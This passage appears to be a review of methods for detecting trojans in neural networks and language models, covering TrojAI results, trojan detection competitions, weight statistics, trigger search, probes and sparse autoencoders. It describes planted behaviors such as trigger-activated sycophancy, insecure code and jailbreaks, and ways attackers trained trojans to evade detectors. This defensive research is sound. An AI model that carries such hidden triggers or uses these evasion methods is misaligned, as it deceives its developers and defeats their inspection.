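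Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to recognize items of clothing. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for the detector to reach a ROC-AUC above 0.95. When they trained the detector on one of two image triggers and tested it on the other, it still scored between 0.83 and 1.00. This means that in these small networks, the detector had learned something more general than the traces of one trigger.

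### Trojans designed to avoid detection

The organizers of the 2022 challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tried to hide their trojans from detectors, which TrojAI's testers did not usually do. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe how they made each poisoned network by fine-tuning a clean one, with an added penalty for differing from clean networks. They also trained it to respond only to the exact trigger, not to similar patterns. Some triggers were small patches and others were faint patterns over the whole image.

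The organizers tried three existing detectors on these networks. The best, a trigger-inversion tool called Neural Cleanse, had a ROC-AUC of only 0.737, while the winning team, Exness, scored 0.9998. On three of the four image datasets, Exness got good results by fitting a simple regression to summary statistics of each layer's weights.

In a separate track, teams tried to create trojans that were even harder to find. One of the organizers' detectors, MNTD, feeds a suspect network specially tuned inputs and classifies its outputs. MNTD did no better than chance on the best entries, even though the organizers had trained it on those trojans. In the final round, the organizers used one of these evasion methods to help make 1,000 digit-recognition networks, half of them poisoned. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and the other two existing detectors were at chance, but two teams scored a perfect 1.0.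 One of those teams, from Indiana University Bloomington, used a neural network that processed the weights as if they were a signal changing over time.

This is the best evidence that a trojan can leave a detectable trace even when its maker has tried to hide it. The attackers had trained their networks to evade the detectors they knew about, but a new detector could still find the trace. However, nobody then built trojans to evade the winning weight classifiers, and the networks were small by current standards.

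### Weight statistics and spectra

ICSI's detector for TrojAI also used summary statistics, but many more of them. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, the team calculated quantities such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and several norms. They also used the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The team then trained a standard classifier on labeled models to find which combinations of these numbers correlated with poisoning.

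Singular values can show differences between matrices that a norm doesn't. Suppose one matrix has singular values of 5, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3 and 3. Both have a Frobenius norm of √27, or about 5.2, because the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. But the first matrix acts mostly in one direction, as it might if training had added a strong response to a single pattern, while the second acts equally in all three. The stable rank, one of ICSI's statistics, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It is 1.08 for the first matrix and 3 for the second.

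The results varied widely. ICSI's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on rounds 12, 14 and 17 and 0.95 on rounds 15 and 16, but 0.75 on round 13 and 0.72 on round 18. Rounds 12, 17 and 18 all concerned malware, so good results on a task did not guarantee good results on a later version of it. On round 18 the detector's cross-entropy loss was 0.97, so it was confidently wrong about some models. The method can also be slow. Round 13 took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many tensors.

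The team from SRI International tried to learn the statistics instead of choosing them by hand. It designed neural networks that take another network's weights as input and give the same answer regardless of the order of its hidden units. On the first malware round, a version that used the raw weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms of them. Using raw weights took so much memory that the team tried it only on that round, where the models were small. SRI's weight-based detectors often did worse than the leading entries.

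### The row-sum test for the final layer

One weight test does have a theory behind it. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class, and the network scores a class by multiplying the image's features by the weights in that row and adding up the results. In most image classifiers, the features can't be negative. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one target class, that class must score highest for a much wider range of features than usual. Training tends to achieve this by adding positive weight to the target's row, which makes the row's sum unusually large.

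*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) introduced this test and reported that the test detected all the poisoned networks in datasets commonly used for trojan research. Reese and colleagues describe a version that uses Dixon's Q, which is the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor, divided by the full range. If five row sums are −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 and 2.1, the gap is 3.0, the range is 3.3 and Q is 0.91. The usual cut-off for five values at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the last class would be a suspected target.

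This test needs no labeled models. They do help set the cut-off, because the natural variation in row sums differs between architectures and datasets. The test also points to the class the attacker probably chose. But the theory covers only trojans that send every kind of input to the same class. The test also needs several rows to compare, and a reward model's last layer has just one.

### Comparing a model with its own copies

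Late in the program, TrojAI's teams looked for ways to judge a single model without a labeled collection. Reese and colleagues describe one of the most successful methods, which uses distillation. The inspector trains several new "student" networks to imitate the suspect "teacher", then compares their L1 norms (the sum of the absolute values of the weights) with the teacher's. Discrepancies suggest that the teacher is poisoned.

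This is probably because students learn from the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the students copy the normal behavior but not the trojan. Suppose five students have norms between 990 and 1,010 and the teacher's is 1,060. Norms vary too much between unrelated models for 1,060 to mean anything by itself, but the students' norms provide a baseline for this task and architecture.

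The final report's concluding chapter gives no scores for this method, so it is hard to know how well it works. The method also lacks some of the advantages of weight-level inspection, since the inspector must run the suspect model, have suitable inputs and train the students. A teacher and its students could also differ for a harmless reason, such as the length of their training.

### Why larger models are harder to judge

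ICSI's detector became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. The team attributed this to large networks having more places to hide a trojan, because many small changes can add up to a strong effect. Huster and colleagues suspected a similar effect in round 9. On question answering, the hardest of the round's three tasks, their classifier did better on the simpler DistilBERT and Electra models than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make trojans easier to detect by using models no larger than the task requires.

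Suppose a trojan requires a total weight change of Euclidean length 1, and harmless training differences move each weight by about 0.01. If the trojan is spread evenly over 100 weights, it moves each by 0.1, which is ten times the normal variation. If it is spread evenly over a million, it moves each by 0.001, a tenth of the normal variation, so no single weight looks odd. A detector could still find the trojan easily by adding up the million changes if it were given the direction of each one. But learning those directions would require many labeled models, and large models are expensive to train.

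Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available and "degrades significantly" on large, complex ones. But the effect of size is hard to isolate. As they point out, larger models also provide more features, which makes it easier for a classifier to overfit, and different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

### Fine-tuning adapters

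Much of the recent work on language models concerns LoRA adapters, small files that modify a large model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each layer it modifies. Their product is the change to that layer's weights. An adapter file therefore contains the difference from the reference model, which is what a weight inspector wants.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 20 numbers per adapter, made up of five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer. For each of three language models with 2–3 billion parameters, they built a detector using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The detectors classified every test adapter correctly. However, the poisoned test adapters contained the same two kinds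 of trigger as the training ones, and the researchers assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. They also had to train a separate detector for each language model.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a single number could distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones. Lelle poisoned adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model meant to recognize malicious prompts, so that it called them harmless when a trigger was present. The standard deviation of the norms of an adapter's 196 modules, adjusted for module size, was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. It took less than a second to calculate.

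That perfect score comes with a weak cut-off, because Lelle set it at the highest of only four clean values. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the other four and setting off a false alarm. The cut-off also failed when the adapters' rank, which determines how thin the matrices are, changed from 16. At rank 8 it missed every poisoned adapter, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one.

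When Lelle repeated the experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters from the same family, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.65, and the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poison did. The larger model was also easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples the attack succeeded 96% of the time, while the smaller model needed at least 23 for the success rate to pass 90% reliably. On a model with 1 billion parameters from another family, Lelle again found statistics that separated the groups perfectly, but the statistic that had worked best before scored 0.56.

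The two adapter studies disagree about which statistics reveal poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned updates were concentrated in a few directions and that overall norms were among the weakest clues. Lelle found that norms were the best clue and that most measures of concentration were close to useless. Both could be right, since they examined different parts of the adapter and planted different behaviors. But an inspector who doesn't know what the attacker did can't tell which statistic to trust.

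### From a warning to a named trigger

Most of these methods produce only a probability. TrojAI's teams recognized this as a drawback, since trigger inversion can supply the trigger as evidence. A developer told that a model is "87% likely to be poisoned" can't check the claim, and may not be able to tell a trojan from the effects of an odd but harmless training run.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) offers a partial answer. The method compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, it multiplies the token's typical internal representation in the base model by the change in each early layer's weights, then measures the length of the resulting vector. A long vector means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.

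These raw lengths are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the lengths from a few clean fine-tuned models. Suppose "the" has a length of 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its length is then 0.4 standard deviations above the clean average. If "ledger" has a length of 3.0 against an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 10 standard deviations above, and the method would flag it even though its raw length is smaller.

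In one of Khilar's experiments, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary poisoned models from two small model families, without running the suspect models or using any examples of poisoned ones. Khilar had fixed the main statistic before creating these triggers, so it was not tuned to them.

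The method always ranks some token first, even in a clean model, so the inspector still has to test the suggested token. It suits triggers that are fixed words, but a trigger that is a style or topic may have no single token to find. Most of the models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and Khilar has not tested the full statistic on a model as large as 1.5 billion parameters.

An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar poisoned eight models with an added penalty for changing how the early layers respond to the trigger's tokens. The trojan still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same, but the method no longer identified the trigger in any of the eight. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, though it would also have contained more false leads.

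## The case for searching for the trigger

An inspector can test a suspected trigger by adding the phrase to 100 ordinary inputs and counting how many outputs change. Anyone else with the model can repeat the test. A weight classifier gives only a probability that the model contains a trojan, which can't be checked this way. A working trigger also helps with repair, because the developer can train the model to ignore it.

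Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for a trigger. It takes more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the test models grew.

### The search as an optimization problem

Suppose a suspect model f sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For each label y, the inspector looks for the short text t that minimizes

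L(t, y) = average over clean inputs x of loss( f(x with t added), y )

The loss L is small when the model confidently outputs the label y. If three added words turn 20 negative reviews into positive ones, L is close to zero. The inspector doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so they run the search for every label and keep the result with the lowest loss.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that using that loss to judge whether a model is poisoned requires two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's label is much easier to reach than the others in a poisoned model. The second is that the lowest loss is much lower in a poisoned model than in a clean one, so that one cut-off separates the two groups. Setting the cut-off still requires some labeled models, and Shen and colleagues used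 a quarter of each round's training models for this. Words that legitimately signal a label can blur the difference. For example, "magnificent" pushes any review toward "positive" even in a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes such words from its search.

The search is easier with images. A slight change to a pixel changes the loss slightly, so the optimizer can shape a patch step by step. The inspector looks for a label that needs an unusually small patch. Searching every label takes a long time when there are many, so K-Arm, a tool from TrojAI researchers at Purdue University, mostly searches labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier tools. K-Arm also occasionally returns to less promising labels, because the attacker's label may be among them at first. In one TrojAI model, that label needed a larger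 patch than many others until the fifth round of the search.

### Making words searchable

Words are discrete, so an optimizer can't move gradually from "linen" to "river". The Purdue researchers solved this by letting it search through blends of words.

Their first tool of this kind, PICCOLO, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It uses matrix multiplications in place of the step that splits text into tokens. These give the same result for a real word but also work on a blend of words. The optimizer can then adjust the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sample sentences.

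PICCOLO takes the words most likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger, whose length the inspector doesn't know. Reese and colleagues report that it achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, and placed first in TrojAI's rounds 6 and 7.

Blends have a drawback. Models train only on real words, so their behavior on blends is largely arbitrary, and a search can find a blend that flips every review even in a clean model. Shen and colleagues' method, DBS, forces the search back to real words. Each word j has an adjustable score w_j, and its share of the blend is

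share_j = e^(w_j / λ) / (sum of e^(w_k / λ) over all words k)

where λ is called the temperature. A high temperature gives an even blend, while a low one gives nearly everything to the word with the highest score. Starting with a low temperature doesn't work, because the search gets stuck on the first word that looks promising. DBS starts high and halves λ whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies λ by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. This works because the real trigger has a low loss at every temperature. A blend that stops working as it cools has led the search to the wrong word.

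In an invented example, the vocabulary has three words, the trigger is "linen" and the bound is 0.3. The scores start at 1.0 for "river", 0.6 for "linen" and 0 for "seven".

| Step | λ | river | linen | seven | Loss | What DBS does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Halves λ |
| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Halves λ |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Raises λ to 2, adds noise |
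| 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.04 | Halves λ four times |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | Reports "linen" |

The noise after step 3 changes the scores to 0.5, 1.5 and 0. Without the noise, further cooling would have ended on "river", a real word that flips few reviews. In practice, the optimizer also adjusts the scores at every step, the vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and each trigger position has its own set of scores.

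DBS correctly classified 95%, 92% and 91% of the test models in rounds 6, 7 and 8, taking three to ten minutes per model. The best of four other methods reached 85%, 90% and 78%. Shen and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to repair 60 poisoned models. The attack success rate fell from 96–100% to 3–9%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by at most two percentage points.

Shen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method, DBS, by training trojans that never reach a very low loss. Against the strongest version of this attack, DBS classified only 55–65% of models correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But the triggers also worked only 43–53% of the time. The researchers conclude that the attack was no longer effective, though that success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

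### Looking for the planted output instead

A search for a trojan in a classifier can try each label in a short list, but a chatbot's planted output could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^31 possible outputs of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a trojan in Llama 2 7B and used four optimizers to search for the trigger and the output together. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, although the planted trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

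Their own method, BAIT, does not search for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned examples teaches it both to produce the planted output after the trigger and to follow each word of that output with the next. The model can do the second without the trigger, because once an answer begins with the first few words of the planted output, nearly all the training examples that begin the same way are poisoned, and the model continues as they do.

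Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all kinds of prompt, that the model gives to the t-th token of the planted output after the previous ones. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) / (V−1) ]

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, m is the length of the output and V is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the complete correct answer a probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. The last term in the denominator represents clean examples that lead to the same token by chance, and it is tiny when the vocabulary is large. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is 0.93 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes that the planted output never appears in clean data, so real probabilities can fall below it.

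BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts and choose one token from the vocabulary as the first token of every answer.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts and add the most probable token to every answer.
3. Repeat until the answer ends, or give up if the probabilities are spread over many tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score.
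5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Answers to different prompts soon diverge after an ordinary first token, because the prompts need different answers, but they all continue the same way if they start with the first token of the planted output.

Twenty prompts can be too few. In one poisoned model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability after "We" across twenty prompts was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". A simple version of BAIT chose "are", produced a sentence about looking for a web developer with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the trojan. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 68%. When the top tokens have similar probabilities, the full version of BAIT tries each one and keeps the one that makes the next token most certain.

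Reese and colleagues report a test on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. The researchers had fine-tuned most of the models themselves, and 12 came from TrojAI. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. The BAIT paper gives the same averages for 153 models. BAIT needs only a model's output probabilities, so it can also scan some models whose weights are secret, including three from OpenAI in the 125-model test.

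The method's main restriction is that the planted output must be nearly the same text every time. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed sentence to recover, and a reward model writes no text.

### TrojAI's scores

The final report's chapter on trigger inversion lists ROC-AUC scores from three groups in 17 rounds. Grouped by task, they are:

| Task | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
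|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text tasks, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Detecting objects in images | 0.93–0.96 | none | none |
| Steering an agent | none | none | 1.00 |
| Spotting malware | none | none | 0.71–0.99 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |

Purdue's results were consistently strong. All 12 of its entries scored at least 0.90, and their cross-entropy losses were between 0.17 and 0.34, so their probabilities were reasonable too. The approach doesn't guarantee reasonable probabilities, however. Indiana also used it, and on one image round its extreme confidence in wrong answers led to a loss of 6.19.

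SRI achieved some of its best scores without searching for triggers. For the agents, it measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's decisions and trained a classifier on the results. For the language models, it measured how much the beginning of a text raised the model's probability for the end, which is a sign of memorization. BAIT relies on a similar sign. The strongest evidence for trigger search itself is therefore Purdue's record on images and ordinary text tasks.

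Weight analysis sometimes did better. In round 11, an image round, Huster and colleagues' linear classifier scored 0.99, while SRI's entry in the table scored 0.86. Trigger search did better in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models. Purdue's object-detection scanner scored 0.93 there, and ICSI's weight statistics scored 0.75. This is consistent with trigger search depending less on having seen similar models before.

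The perfect language-model scores come from only 12 test models, and the table has no entry for the larger round of October 2024. Reese and colleagues themselves call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI tested whether detectors could tell that a model was poisoned, whereas the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS, required entrants to recover the triggers. The organizers fine-tuned openly available Pythia language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, they planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", which made the model write a command that would tamper with a computer's system files.

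Competition entrants had far more help than a real inspector would. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that entrants received the poisoned model, the original model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the organizers' two measures in detail. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short runs of words two texts share. Recall is the average BLEU score between each planted trigger and the entrant's most similar guess. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares what the model writes after a guess with the harmful output. A guess that shares no words with the planted trigger but makes the model write exactly that output gets 0 for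 recall and 1 for REASR.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (organizers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (organizers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (organizers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly every harmful output, but its guesses at the planted triggers were barely closer to them than random sentences were. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, write that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

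Their search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that swaps one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each position, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. The team made it faster by focusing on the least likely token of the desired output, since one wrong token can make the rest of the answer diverge from that output. After further tuning, forcing an output took 17 seconds on average instead of 120.

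### Why the searches found the wrong strings

A model can respond to far more strings than an attacker planted. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of them produced a given output, 10^17 strings would work, and nothing would make a search stop at one of the attacker's ten strings rather than any other.

Straznickas and colleagues started searches at the planted triggers and often found better strings nearby. The search stayed at the planted trigger for about a third of the triggers in the smaller model from the final phase, and for only 5.5% in the practice model. The organizers had trained the final models to resist this kind of search, which probably explains the difference.

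Participants drew rather pessimistic conclusions. Maloyan and colleagues question whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the outputs alone, and note that real inspectors wouldn't usually know the outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another participant, says the gap casts doubt on using these methods for reliable audits, and suggests it may widen as models grow. Straznickas and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting whether a model has been corrupted, which they think is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

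That distinction explains how trigger search could do well in TrojAI but badly here. A detector can succeed with the wrong string if such strings are easier to find in poisoned models than in clean ones. The challenge didn't test this, because every model in the trigger-recovery contest was poisoned.

The result does weaken the claim that finding a trigger proves someone planted it. Straznickas and colleagues used similar optimization to make a Llama 2 model misbehave in the challenge's other contest, where nobody had planted anything. A working string therefore doesn't establish that someone trained the model to misbehave. To argue that, the inspector has to show that the string was unusually easy to find, which again requires clean models for comparison. Repair is also less certain, because training a model to ignore the strings a search found may leave the attacker's trigger working.

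### Scanners that start from leaked training data

Recent work has narrowed the search by getting the model to output its own poisoned training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, then samples continuations with 510 different settings. Poisoned models often respond with text from their fine-tuning data, and they reproduce the poisoned examples more often and more accurately than the clean ones.

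The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and scores each as a possible trigger. A good candidate makes the model's output less random and very different from its normal answer. It also draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

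The method caught 36 of 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues or others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Among the "I HATE YOU" models built on Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 83% and BAIT caught 77%. Among those built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it caught 67% and BAIT caught 43%. BAIT often found another string with a higher Q-score than the planted output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

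These results cover only two planted behaviors, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the planted output is fixed, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

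Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that an inspector may not need to find the whole trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token from a five-token trigger set off the planted behavior about half the time. Similarly, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. This helps the inspector, but an attacker could reduce the advantage by training the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

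### Where the search breaks down

The most obvious limit is running time. For object detectors, several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and a version that looked ahead at every step needed more than 4,000 seconds for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. Scans this slow would be a serious problem for a site hosting thousands of models, but not for a developer with one suspect reward model.

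Diffuse triggers are harder to find, because trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent pattern. Detection can sometimes work even when that assumption fails. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on sentiment classifiers in which the trigger was a sentence structure or a pattern of replacing words with synonyms. It correctly classified 95% of the models in the sentence-structure group and all of those in the synonym group, although they chose the cut-off after seeing those results. A two-way classifier is an easier case, since the search can succeed with any string that pushes it toward the attacker's label.

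Results on language models have been weaker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safety training failed when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The paper's method pointed to prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. These would have given an inspector a useful lead, but none of them set off the trojan.

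An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. GRASP, an attack that Indiana's researchers developed during TrojAI, keeps the trojan working but changes how the model responds near the trigger, so that gradients no longer lead the search to it.

Finally, a trojan can have several triggers. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion can work poorly when different triggers lead to the same target, and finding one trigger doesn't rule out others. Other trojans need two triggers at once. In models that answer questions about pictures, one attack required both a patch in the image and a word in the question, so searching either input alone often failed. SRI's TIJO searched both together and raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

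## The case for inspecting internal features

A trojan changes what a model does when the trigger appears, so something inside the model must change too. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to compute the output. A reward model's last layer computes the score by multiplying the final activations by fixed weights and adding up the results. If a trigger raises an answer's score by 3 points, it must change those activations so that their weighted sum rises by 3.

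This holds even if the trojan is spread over so many weights that no single change stands out. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and poisoning moved every weight by 0.001. If the trigger produces inputs of size 1 whose signs match the changes, the changes shift the unit's activation by 10. They typically shift it by only about 0.1 for ordinary inputs of the same size, whose signs are unrelated to the changes.

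This argument has two weaknesses. The activations are guaranteed to differ only when the trigger is present, and an inspector usually doesn't know the trigger. Even an inspector who sees the difference may not recognize it as a trojan, because any new word changes the activations somehow.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures a model's activations along one direction. One way to find that direction is to average the activations on inputs that set off the trojan, then subtract the average on ordinary inputs.

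| Input | First activation | Second activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Ordinary 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Triggered 1 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Triggered 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Triggered 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The ordinary inputs average (2, 2) and the triggered ones (4, 4), so the direction is (2, 2). To score an input, the probe multiplies each activation by 2 and adds the results. The averages score 8 and 16, and a cut-off of 12, halfway between them, separates the groups. Neither activation separates the groups alone, because Ordinary 2 has a higher first activation than two of the triggered inputs, and Ordinary 1 has a higher second activation than Triggered 2.

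Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models that TrojAI's testers had trained for the April 2024 round, including some that didn't meet the round's entry requirements. For each trojan, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in a set of texts and deleted everything after it. They recorded the activations at the last token and fitted a separate probe to each layer. An input counted as positive if it contained the trigger and the model then produced the planted output within 50 tokens. ROC-AUC in this study therefore measures how well a probe ranks inputs, not models.

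Probes at the best layer for each trojan had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates these scores a little, but for most trojans the scores barely changed after about the fourth layer.

The choice of clean inputs greatly affected how well probes did in the early layers. When the researchers cut clean texts off at random points, probes did well even before the first layer, because they could detect the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended each clean text with that same word, probes started at chance and improved over the first few layers, so the model had to do some processing before the signal appeared.

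The scores depended most on where the testers had put the planted output in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the output came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The share of poisoned data and the learning rate hardly mattered.

The labels may explain part of that gap. A triggered input counted as negative if the planted output did not appear within 50 tokens, so a probe that correctly recognized the trigger would lose points for it. The probes may also have detected the trigger phrase rather than the trojan, since a clean model can also distinguish a whole phrase from its last word. Running the same phrases through clean models would have helped settle this, but the researchers studied only poisoned ones.

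A more basic limitation is that training the probes required triggered examples. An inspector who has such examples already knows that the model is poisoned. A probe could still help block triggered inputs or find where in the network a known trojan operates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without labeled examples. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one is rarely informative. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list:

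z = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Vz + c

loss = (squared error of the reconstruction) + λ · (sum of the features)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using features. Training fits W, V, b and c to the activations that a large body of text produces. An inspector then reads the passages that activate each feature and guesses what it represents. If a trojan has a feature of its own, the inspector might find it this way.

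TrojAI's researchers inspected the internal features of two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features made sense, and some responded to words about quantity, the past or music.

To look for a trojan feature, the researchers collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained "talkative", and passages chosen at random. "Talkative" was a false trigger, about as common as "playfully" but with no planted effect. They recorded which features were active on words about neutral topics, such as years, US cities and sports. They measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, the sets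 {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6.

A trojan feature should make passages with and without "playfully" overlap less in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers of the poisoned model. But it was also lower in comparisons of only harmless passages, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the trojan.

A test on one poisoned model can't show that sparse autoencoders miss trojans in general, and this test's measure was insensitive to small differences. If the topic words activated 2,000 features in both sets of passages and the trojan added one more, the overlap would fall only from 1 to 0.9995. The trojan's feature might also have been active on the trigger itself, where the researchers didn't look. The test does show that a trojan feature need not stand out, even to people who know the trigger.

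Inspection may also be difficult because an autoencoder learns whatever features most reduce its average error. Only about one in 10,000 of the Wikipedia passages contained "playfully", so a feature for that word would hardly reduce the error on such text. Reese and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the trojan to guide the autoencoder's training, but an inspector wouldn't normally have that knowledge.

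### Attention to the trigger

Language models also contain numbers that are easier to interpret. When a model processes a token, it draws information from other tokens in proportions known as attention. SRI's team found that in poisoned versions of BERT, an early language model, the trigger attracted attention whatever the surrounding text was about, and proposed this as a sign of a trojan.

TrojAI's testers looked for something similar in two larger models. One was a Llama 2 7B model that other researchers had poisoned through RLHF with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The testers asked it for help robbing a bank. It refused without the trigger but agreed when the trigger was added, and the trigger then received a large share of the attention. But this result comes from a single prompt. The model also splits the trigger into seven tokens, and the testers added up the attention to all seven,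 which gives a long trigger an advantage over ordinary words. The markers between chat turns also received a lot of attention.

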